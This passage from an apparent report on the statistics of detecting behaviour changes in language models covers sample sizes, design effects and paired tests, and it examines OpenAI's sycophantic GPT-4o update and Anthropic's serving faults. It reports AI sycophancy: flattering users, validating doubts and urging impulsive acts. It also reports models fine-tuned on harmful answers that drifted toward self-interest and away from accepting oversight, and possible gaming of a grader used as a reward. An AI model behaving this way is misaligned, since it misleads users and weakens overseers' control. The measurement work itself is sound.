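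Tests with few replies per prompt miss many prompts that can fail, but they don't bias the average failure rate, which has the same expected value with three replies per prompt as with 100. Broadwater concludes that such tests can substantially understate risk. One model Broadwater tested, Gemma 3N E4B, scored 0.978 out of 1 in the three-reply test, while the grades for its 9,000 replies to the same prompts at the same temperature imply a score of about 0.88. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so something else, such as the scoring, probably differed between the two tests.

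### Prompts and replies in the Claude 2 model card

A failure rate can be a share of prompts or of replies, and published results don't always make clear which. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 replies in all. For four of the prompts, the model produced a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal.

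Four of the 328 prompts produced at least one harmful reply, a rate of 1.2 percent with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. The rate per reply would better reflect what users receive, but the card does not give the number of harmful replies. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five, the total was between 4 and 20, and the per-reply rate in this test was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. According to the card, one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of the sampled replies.

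A per-prompt rate also depends on how many replies the tester collects. If every reply had a 1 percent chance of failure, a tester would expect to see at least one failure on 4.9 percent of prompts with five replies per prompt, and on 18.2 percent with 20. Someone comparing two model cards that used different numbers of replies could mistake this gap for a difference between the models.

### The design effect

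To work out how much repeated replies are worth, let m be the number of replies to each prompt and r the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. As before, the mark for one reply has variance p(1 − p). Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of replies adds 2r × p(1 − p), so the number of failures among the m replies has variance:

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

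If the replies were independent, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is called the design effect. The effective sample size is the total number of replies divided by the design effect, and it is the number of independent replies that would estimate the rate just as precisely.

For 100 prompts with five replies each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 500 replies give as much information as 500/3, or about 167, independent replies. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the standard error is √(0.09/167) = 2.3 percentage points, whereas the formula for 500 independent replies gives 1.3.

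The effective sample size for 100 prompts grows slowly as replies are added:

| Replies per prompt | Total replies | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 182 | 133 | 105 |
| 5 | 500 | 357 | 167 | 109 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 526 | 182 | 110 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 917 | 198 | 111 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by r, the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With r = 0.5, a million replies to 100 prompts count as fewer than 200 independent replies.

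The correlation r is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. In the earlier example, where 80 percent of prompts never led to sycophancy and 20 percent led to it half the time, that share is 0.04/0.09 = 0.44.

Measured correlations between replies to the same prompt vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individuals in their answers, found r = 0.258. With 20 replies per prompt, its 2,400 replies gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, collected 6,750 replies to 225 short scenarios at temperature 0, or 30 per scenario. Treating them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times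 too small. That is about √30, the factor expected if all 30 replies to a scenario were identical, so the repetitions added almost no information.

Repeated grading has the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten verdicts on one item from the same model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts.

If a session has no failures, the tester can't estimate r, because every mark is 0. Suppose 100 prompts produce five clean replies each. Treating the replies as independent gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/500, or 0.6 percent. Assuming r = 0.5 gives roughly 3/167, or 1.8 percent, though Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in such formulas is only an approximation. Counting each prompt once gives 3/100, or 3 percent, and this bound is valid for any r.

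### Turns, templates and favorite prompts

Replies within one conversation are also correlated. A tester who marks every reply in 50 conversations of ten replies each gets 500 marks. With r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 marks are worth about 135 independent ones. This figure is approximate because the formula treats all pairs of replies as equally correlated. A model that has just given in to a user may well do so again in the next reply, while its first and last replies may be less correlated. Giving each conversation a single mark, as in the earlier calculations, avoids the problem.

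Many testers have favorite prompts that they try on every new model. Sending ten favorites 50 times each also produces 500 replies, but with r = 0.5 the design effect is 25.5, so the replies give only about as much information as 20 independent ones. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points. The favorites may also be unrepresentative, especially if the tester chose them because earlier models had failed on them, and the design effect doesn't correct for that bias.

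Rewording a prompt helps only to the extent that the new version produces different behavior. Kaur points out that safety tests often contain families of prompts built from the same template. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29 percent of the nominal one.

The same arithmetic applies to the ten launch-day testers who pooled 500 conversations per model. Each tester has their own interests, so one tester's conversations will probably resemble one another a little. If r is 0.05 within each tester's 50 conversations, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the 500 conversations estimate one model's rate about as precisely as 145 independent conversations would.

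### Clustered standard errors

Testers rarely know r in advance, and some prompts or passages may have more replies than others. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, a social-science technique that uses the data to account for the correlation. His 2024 paper brought the technique into language-model evaluation, and later researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, build on his version.

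The tester subtracts the overall failure rate from each mark and adds up the results for each prompt. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared prompt totals, divided by the number of replies N:

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared prompt totals) / N

Suppose 10 of 100 prompts fail in all five replies and the other 90 never fail. The overall rate is 10 percent. Each failing prompt has a total deviation from that rate of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and each clean prompt has a total deviation of 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. The squares sum to 10 × 20.25 + 90 × 0.25 = 225, so the standard error is √225/500 = 0.03, or 3 points. This is the same as for 100 independent replies, because the other 400 replies added no information. The simple formula gives 1.3 points.

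Miller calculated simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, 9.3, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

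Clustered standard errors work best with many prompts. A tester who uses ten favorite prompts has only ten totals for estimating how much prompts differ, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

### More replies or more prompts

Miller's split of the variance into a part between prompts and a part within them also shows what resampling (collecting several replies to each prompt) can achieve. With n prompts and K replies to each:

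variance of the observed rate = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

Sampling more replies per prompt reduces only the second part, the variance within prompts. In the sycophancy example, the variance is 0.04 between prompts and 0.05 within them. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 3.0 points for one reply each, 2.2 for five and 2.0 for an unlimited number. Sampling one reply to each of 500 different prompts gives a standard error of 1.3 points, with the same total number of replies as five to each of 100 prompts.

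Resampling reduces variance more when most prompts have intermediate failure rates. In Miller's example, the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so the variance is 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 within them. Two replies per prompt then reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

New prompts are the better use of a budget if they cost no more than extra replies, but good prompts can take much longer to write than a model takes to answer them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of replies per prompt:

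K = √[(variance within / variance between) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a reply)]

If a prompt costs 20 times as much as a reply, the sycophancy figures give K = √(1.25 × 20) = 5. Resampling was less useful on their programming problems. For about 80 percent of them, all five runs passed or all five failed, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14 percent. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and the gain would probably be larger at a higher temperature.

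Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation within prompts, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between prompts. In his example, a model gives one-word answers, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A tester who wants to know how often ordinary users see a behavior should use the same temperature those users get.

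### Giving both models the same prompts

Differences between prompts make a single rate less certain, but they can make a comparison more precise if the old and new models answer the same prompts. An unusually difficult set of prompts raises both failure rates, and much of that effect cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. *Who Gets Named* therefore doesn't apply the design effect to comparisons between models that share prompts, because the correction would go in the wrong direction.

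With one reply from each model, every prompt has one of four outcomes. The table shows their probabilities for a rise from 5 to 10 percent in two cases:

| Outcome | New model only adds failures | Models fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Only the old model fails | 0 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Only the new model fails | 5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Neither fails | 90 percent | 85.5 percent |

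Score a prompt +1 if only the new model fails, −1 if only the old one fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in the failure rate, δ. The squared score is 1 whenever the models disagree, so its average is the disagreement rate, D. The variance of the score is therefore D − δ², or simply D if the rate hasn't changed. The same steps as for two separate samples then give the number of prompts:

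n = [1.96 √D + 0.8416 √(D − δ²)]² / δ²

If the new model only adds failures, D is 0.05:

n = [1.96 √0.05 + 0.8416 √0.0475]² / 0.0025 = (0.4383 + 0.1834)² / 0.0025 ≈ 155

If the models fail independently, D is 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14:

n = [1.96 √0.14 + 0.8416 √0.1375]² / 0.0025 = (0.7334 + 0.3121)² / 0.0025 ≈ 437

In the better case, the test needs 155 prompts and 310 replies, compared with 870 replies when the models get separate prompts. In the worse case, sharing prompts saves no replies, since the unpaired test needs 435 per model. Most comparisons fall between the two. If the old model alone fails on 1 percent of prompts and the new one alone fails on 6 percent, D is 0.07 and the test needs 218 prompts.

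*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of this test for checking whether a faster or cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy. The paper's version is based on a 1947 test by the psychologist Quinn McNemar and uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way.

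Suppose that in a test of 200 prompts, both models fail on 7, only the old one fails on 1 and only the new one fails on 8. The chance of 8 or more heads in 9 coin flips is 10/512, or 0.020, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.039. A tester who ignored the pairing would compare 8 failures out of 200 with 15 out of 200 and get a p-value of about 0.13. The change is significant in the paired test because that test excludes the 7 prompts on which both models failed.

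The gain from pairing can be large when two models are nearly the same. According to Kübler and colleagues, an optimized model typically has about 50 percent accuracy and disagrees with the original on about 10 percent of questions. At these figures, the variance of the difference in accuracy is a fifth of what the unpaired formula gives. With enough questions, their method could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 percentage points.

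They also suggest removing prompts on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since these make the test larger without adding evidence of a change. This makes sense for checking a compressed copy of a model. It is riskier for an update that might change behavior in unexpected ways, because a new kind of failure could appear on the removed prompts. The failure rate on the remaining prompts also no longer estimates the overall failure rate.

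### Resampling in a paired test

Because replies vary randomly, one model can fail on a prompt where the other succeeds, even if both have the same failure rate on that prompt. Suppose the old model fails half the time on 10 percent of prompts and never on the rest. The update doesn't change the failure rate on those prompts, but it makes the model fail half the time on another 10 percent. The overall rate again rises from 5 to 10 percent, and no prompt has become safer. Only the old model fails on 2.5 percent of prompts, and only the new one fails on 7.5 percent, so D is 0.1 and the test needs 312 prompts instead of 155.

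Several replies per prompt average out some of this variation. Miller's sample-size formula for a paired test with K replies from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × (variance of the true differences + variance within prompts, old and new / K) / δ²

In this example, the true failure rates differ by 0.5 on 10 percent of prompts and by 0 on the rest, so the variance of the difference across prompts is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.0225. The variances within prompts are 0.025 for the old model and 0.05 for the new one.

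| Replies per prompt from each model | Prompts needed | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 614 |
| 5 | 118 | 1,180 |
| Unlimited | 71 | – |

The figure of 307 is slightly below 312 because Miller's formula uses the same variance for the false-alarm threshold and the power. Sampling five replies per prompt nearly doubles the total number of replies but cuts the number of prompts by more than half, which is worthwhile if prompts are scarce.

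Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that sampling many replies per question usually helps a great deal in paired tests, where both models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 points to be significant with separate questions and one reply to each. With shared questions, it had to reach 8 points with one reply to each, and only 2 to 4 points with many replies averaged.

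Zhou and colleagues found that repetition gained little, but they calculated the uncertainty of one model's score, which depends mostly on how difficult the problems are. A paired comparison cancels out much of that difficulty, so random variation in the replies makes up a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. Wang also found that this variation mattered more at temperatures of 0.7 to 1 than at low ones.

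Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one reply per question, the variance of a paired difference is about p(1 − p), half the unpaired variance. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would then take about 218 prompts. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for sycophancy.

Miller's own planning example asks how many questions a test needs to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80 percent power. He scores each question by the model's probability of giving the right answer, which removes the random variation in replies, and takes the variance of the differences to be 1/9:

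n = 2.8016² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

He therefore suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. *GYROval* cites this figure when acknowledging that its 225 scenarios give it limited statistical power.

The example contains a small arithmetic error. Miller assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The variance of the differences is therefore 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, not 1/9, which gives 727 questions.

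The requirement of 727 questions assumes no random variation in a model's replies to the same question. Grading one sampled yes-or-no reply per question adds a variance of 1/6 for each model and raises the requirement to 3,634 questions. With ten replies per question from each model, the test needs 1,018 questions and 20,360 replies across the two models.

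## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained almost immediately. The company had tested the update in several ways before release, and some of its experts had doubts.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it to make its personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement on the episode. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI later wrote in a review that the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, an idea ChatGPT said had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to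 limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

### What each check measured

OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Its review describes the other checks as follows:

| Check | What it measured | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
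| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some experts said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | OpenAI had none in its launch process | None |

OpenAI decided that the users' positive signals outweighed the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

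Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch, but OpenAI's review says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Neither account mentions any measurement of sycophancy.

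OpenAI has not published how many test conversations it ran or the sycophancy rates before and after the update. The calculations below therefore use assumed rates to estimate what such checks could have detected.

Even a good comparison with the previous version might have understated the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so comparing the April version with the late-March version that OpenAI restored would have measured only the latest part of the increase.

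### Changes in tone

A shift in tone affects nearly every reply, so each reply a tester reads provides some evidence of it. If a yes-or-no event occurs in only 5 percent of replies, a tester has to read many of them to see even a few cases.

Suppose a grader scores every reply for warmth, and one model's scores have a standard deviation of σ. With n replies per model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For 80 percent power, the true difference must again be 2.8016 standard errors. If the update raises the average by d standard deviations, this gives:

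n = 2 × 2.8016² / d² = 15.7/d²

A tester who already knows the old model's average needs half as many replies from the new model and none from the old one:

| Shift in the average score | Replies per model | New replies if the old average is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 252 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 785 |

(For samples as small as 16, the tester also has to estimate the standard deviation, which adds about one reply per model.)

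OpenAI's experts knew the old model well, so their position was probably closer to the last column. If the April update shifted the tone by a full standard deviation, an expert could have noticed after about eight replies. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the shift was, but one that large would explain how a few people could notice something the company's formal evaluations missed.

The gap between 16 replies and the 435 needed for a rise from 5 to 10 percent exaggerates the benefit of grading, because the two changes differ in size. Suppose warmth scores follow a normal curve, and replies count as sycophantic if they score above a cutoff set so that 5 percent of the old model's replies qualify. That cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above the old average. If 10 percent of the new model's replies qualify, the cutoff is only 1.282 standard deviations above the new average, so the average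 has risen by 0.363 standard deviations. Comparing average scores would detect this rise with about 119 replies per model, roughly a quarter of 435. A rise of a full standard deviation would increase the sycophantic share from 5 to 26 percent, which a yes-or-no comparison could detect with 46 replies per model.

Scoring replies on a scale instead of yes or no reduces the required sample less when most replies get the same score. Pulipaka and colleagues scored sycophancy from 1 to 4 and counted a score of 2 or more as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 53.8 percent of scenarios and GPT-6 Astra in 27.4 percent. The published counts of each score imply that detecting a difference this large takes 54 scenarios per model with yes-or-no marks and 44 with average scores. Astra got the lowest possible score in 73 percent of scenarios, where the scale gives no more information than a yes-or-no mark.

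Scores for turns in the same conversation are correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent scores. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with GPT-4o by having two research assistants grade the intensity of good and bad behavior in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, or 280 turns per condition. If the correlation between turns in a conversation were 0.3, those 280 turns would provide only about as much information as 42 independent ones.

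An expert's impression also has an unknown false-alarm rate. OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if all five had been harmless and experts had objected to none of them, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the experts' false-alarm rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent. That record was too short for OpenAI to learn how much weight to give a vague objection.

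A model can become warmer without becoming more sycophantic. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025. A few graded replies could confirm that such an update had made the model warmer, but a tester would have to grade agreement separately to find out whether the model also agreed more often with bad ideas.

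### Prompts that invite flattery

Testers can make a rare behavior more common by choosing prompts that invite it. A request for an opinion on a weak business plan gives the model more opportunity to flatter than a request for a recipe. If an update raises the sycophancy rate on such prompts from 20 to 40 percent, the formula for two models gives a sample size of 82 conversations per model. For a rise from 30 to 60 percent, it gives 42 conversations per model.

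The rate of sycophancy on these prompts differs from the rate in ordinary use. Suppose they make up 5 percent of all conversations and the model is never sycophantic in the rest. A rise from 20 to 40 percent on these prompts then raises the overall rate from 1 to 2 percent. Detecting that change in ordinary traffic takes 2,319 conversations per model, 28 times as many as the targeted test needs. But testers can't use the targeted result to estimate how many users the change affects unless they also know how common such prompts are. The targeted test would also miss an update that made the model praise people who ask for recipes.

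A prompt can also be too provocative. If the old model flatters the user 95 percent of the time, the rate can rise by at most 5 points, no matter how much worse the new model is.

### A/B tests without a sycophancy score

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old or new model and compares the two groups. Such a test can include far more conversations than any expert could read. If OpenAI had graded a million replies from each model for sycophancy and found rates of 5 and 10 percent, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.04 percentage points. But OpenAI recorded approval and usage, not sycophancy, and a test can only detect changes in what it records.

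More data can even strengthen the wrong conclusion. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of ordinary replies and 70 percent of sycophantic ones. When the sycophancy rate is 5 percent, overall approval is:

0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 70 = 60.5 percent

When the sycophancy rate is 10 percent, approval is:

0.90 × 60 + 0.10 × 70 = 61 percent

With 1,000 rated replies per model, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so random variation would hide the half-point rise. With a million per model, it is 0.07 points, and the rise is more than seven standard errors. The company would then have overwhelming evidence that users preferred the new model, but the reason for their preference would be its sycophancy.

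The way OpenAI trained the April update probably made user approval an even weaker check. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which pushed the model toward replies that users liked. The A/B test then used the same kind of ratings to judge whether the model had improved.

The A/B conversations could still have revealed the problem if someone had defined sycophancy and graded a random sample of them. Grading 435 conversations from each model would have given 80 percent power to detect a rise in the sycophancy rate from 5 to 10 percent. Developers can do similar grading before any user sees a new model's responses by replaying real conversations with that model.

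A company can also apply a new measure to an old model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, that the company created for an October update. OpenAI used them to compare the update with the August 15 version, which it had released before the sets existed.

### Watching for twenty changes at once

A sycophancy test would have caught this failure, but the next update may change a different behavior. A careful company therefore tests many behaviors, and each added test increases the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the company tests 20 independent behaviors, each at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

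The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, the same equal split of the 5 percent used earlier for 20 faults. It raises the threshold for reporting a change from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the sample-size formula becomes:

n = [3.0233 × 0.3725 + 0.8416 × 0.3708]² / 0.05² ≈ 828

The requirement nearly doubles, from 435 to 828 conversations per model. It then grows slowly, because large deviations quickly become very unlikely on a normal curve:

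| Behaviors tested | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Conversations per model with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 435 |
| 20 | 64 percent | 828 |
| 100 | 99.4 percent | 1,036 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100 percent | About 1,330 |

A company that grades automatically can check the same conversations for every behavior, so testing for a thousand behaviors takes about three times as many conversations as testing for one. A single tester with 50 conversations per model has a 16 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent in one behavior, but only about a 2 percent chance after correcting for tests of 20 behaviors.

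The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when behaviors move together, as flattery and agreement probably do. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the reported changes, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the p-values of M tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 times its position divided by M. That result and all those before it count as changes. For example, if the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, the first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. The procedure therefore reports three changes, while Bonferroni would report only one.

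### Finding a change and then confirming it

Neither correction works if the tester has no list of behaviors. A tester who reads 50 replies from each model and looks for anything unusual may notice differences in flattery, length, humor, emojis or hundreds of other features. The most striking difference is likely to look significant because there were so many to choose from, and the tester can't correct for the number of comparisons because nobody knows what it is.

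The remedy is to use some conversations to form a hypothesis and fresh ones to test it. A tester might read 20 replies from each model, write down "the new model praises weak plans more often", and grade 435 new conversations per model for that behavior. Because the tester checks only one hypothesis on the new conversations, the result needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many ideas the tester considered while reading the first set. An expert who felt that the April update was slightly off could have supplied the hypothesis.

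*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) automated both stages. The researchers gave an original model and a modified version the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model typically read 20 replies from each version and described how they differed. A second language model then received this description and, one at a time, replies to prompts that the first had not seen. It scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted the description of the original model, without knowing which version had written it.

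If the description is useful, replies from the original model should score higher. Pope and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random reply from the original model scores higher than a random reply from the modified one. A useless description gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.76. They tested each result for significance and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

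For planning, they give an approximate formula for the total number of scored replies N, half from each version, where Δ is the AUC minus 0.5:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3Δ²)

Here z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and z₂ sets the power. Detecting an AUC of 0.62 with a single one-sided test at 80 percent power requires (1.645 + 0.842)² / (3 × 0.12²), or 144 replies. A Bonferroni correction for 135 hypotheses raises z₁ to 3.375 and the number of scored replies per hypothesis to 412, which is less than three times as many.

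The researchers first checked whether the method could find changes they had made themselves. They instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the method four times for each. It recovered the persona in every run, though on average only 65 percent of the prompt groups produced a matching description.

They then studied three real modifications of small, older models. The first trained a model on another model's step-by-step reasoning, the second changed ten stored facts, and the third removed knowledge of Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs:

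| Modification | Statements about values and personality (135 groups) | Unfinished Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Harry Potter removal | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often changed the subject to politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital, so the effects of the edits had probably spread beyond their targets. A conventional test that compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" found almost no change in this model. Removing knowledge of Harry Potter had no detectable effect on the statements about values, but it made the model worse at completing sentences about people and things. A company that tested only the statements about values would have concluded that the removal had no side effects.

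A description that passes the test lets a grader tell the two versions apart, but parts of it may still be wrong. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so the researchers used many replies to each. Their significance test treats these replies as independent, so the p-values for TruthfulQA are probably too small.

The method is better at finding changes in tone than rare failures, which Pope and colleagues acknowledge it can miss. If a behavior occurs in 10 percent of the new model's replies, a sample of 20 contains at most one case 39 percent of the time. The model that writes the description may then have no pattern to describe.

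### A drop of 18 points that became 12

Fresh questions also give a better estimate of a change's size. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He then measured how often each version gave what he calls an aligned answer, such as one that declined power or resources the task didn't require.

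A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behavior with 47 questions, each in six wordings. The combined score of the version trained only on harmful answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But its rate of aligned answers fell by about 18 points on questions about self-interest and by about 16 on questions about accepting human oversight. Kaplan chose these two behaviors for further study and wrote 30 new questions for each, with six wordings per question.

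On the new questions, the self-interest rate fell by 12 points (95 percent interval 8 to 17) compared with a version trained only on correct answers. The oversight rate fell by less than 3 points, which Kaplan treats as only suggestive. He had chosen these behaviors for their large preliminary drops, so some shrinkage was likely. The preliminary interval for self-interest of about 7 to 30 points implies a standard error of about 6. If none of the seven behaviors had changed and all had similar, independent errors, the largest apparent drop would still have averaged about 8 points.

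Kaplan also checked how often the method finds a change when there is none. For each of 40 combinations of model and settings, he asked every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On self-interest, the 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. This check doesn't cover every source of error, because results for an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

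Kaplan's minimum detectable change for self-interest was about 3 points when the model reasoned before it answered and about 8 when it didn't, because answers varied more without reasoning. Even so, the change was easier to detect without reasoning. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the self-interest rate fell by 30 points without reasoning but by only 1.2 points with it, too little to detect. With reasoning, nearly all answers were aligned in both versions, so the rates could differ only slightly. A grader that scored answers from 1 to 7 didn't help, because 97 percent of the comparison version's answers had the top score.

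Kaplan's approach is much less suited to very rare behaviors. He calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent replies per model, which agrees with the formula for two models. In his data, the correlation between different wordings of a question multiplied the variance by up to three, so a test that uses such rewordings could need as many as 12,000 replies per model.

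### OpenAI's sycophancy figures for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that resemble real use and could provoke a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better.

The card's sycophancy scores of 0.145 and 0.052 are probably shares of replies. They match the figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), which reports that "sycophantic replies" fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to elicit them. Neither document says explicitly that the scores are shares, and the card's description, "a score reflecting the level of sycophancy", sounds like an average of graded scores.

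If the figures are shares, detecting a fall from 14.5 to 5.2 percent takes about 160 replies per model. If they are averages of graded scores between 0 and 1, it takes no more than that. A score x in that range is never smaller than x², so scores with an average of μ have a variance of at most μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of yes-or-no marks with the same average. Detecting the smaller difference between 5.2 and 4.0 percent could take up to 4,783 replies per model, or fewer if the analysis pairs replies to the same messages. The card's section on sycophancy gives no sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the reasoning model was really less sycophantic than the fast one.

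OpenAI also wrote that it had used its sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the published results, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well on that grader.

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in an early A/B test, using a random sample of replies. Compared with the most recent GPT-4o, the rate for GPT-5's fast model was 69 percent lower among free users and 75 percent lower among paying users. These falls are similar to the 64 percent implied by 0.145 and 0.052. OpenAI gave only the relative changes, and the sample needed to detect them depends heavily on the starting rate. Detecting a 69 percent fall takes about 417 replies per model if the starting rate is 5 percent, and about 4,300 if it is 0.5 percent. The test also used a later GPT-4o than the version withdrawn in April, so it doesn't measure how sycophantic that version was.

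## Claude faults that affected part of the traffic in 2025 and 2026

Some faults reach only part of a service's conversations, unlike OpenAI's April 2025 update, which changed ChatGPT for everyone who used its default model. When a fault is partial, two people who test the same model on the same day can disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. This happened twice to users of Anthropic's Claude, and each time the company traced the complaints to three overlapping causes.

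### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a month of complaints to errors in the systems that serve Claude to users:

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4, from August 5; fix deployed from September 4 | Worse replies |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code |
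| A compiler bug in the step that picks the next token | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; Opus 3, until September 12; possibly Sonnet 4 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Of the three faults, the company published shares of traffic only for the routing error. The error initially affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

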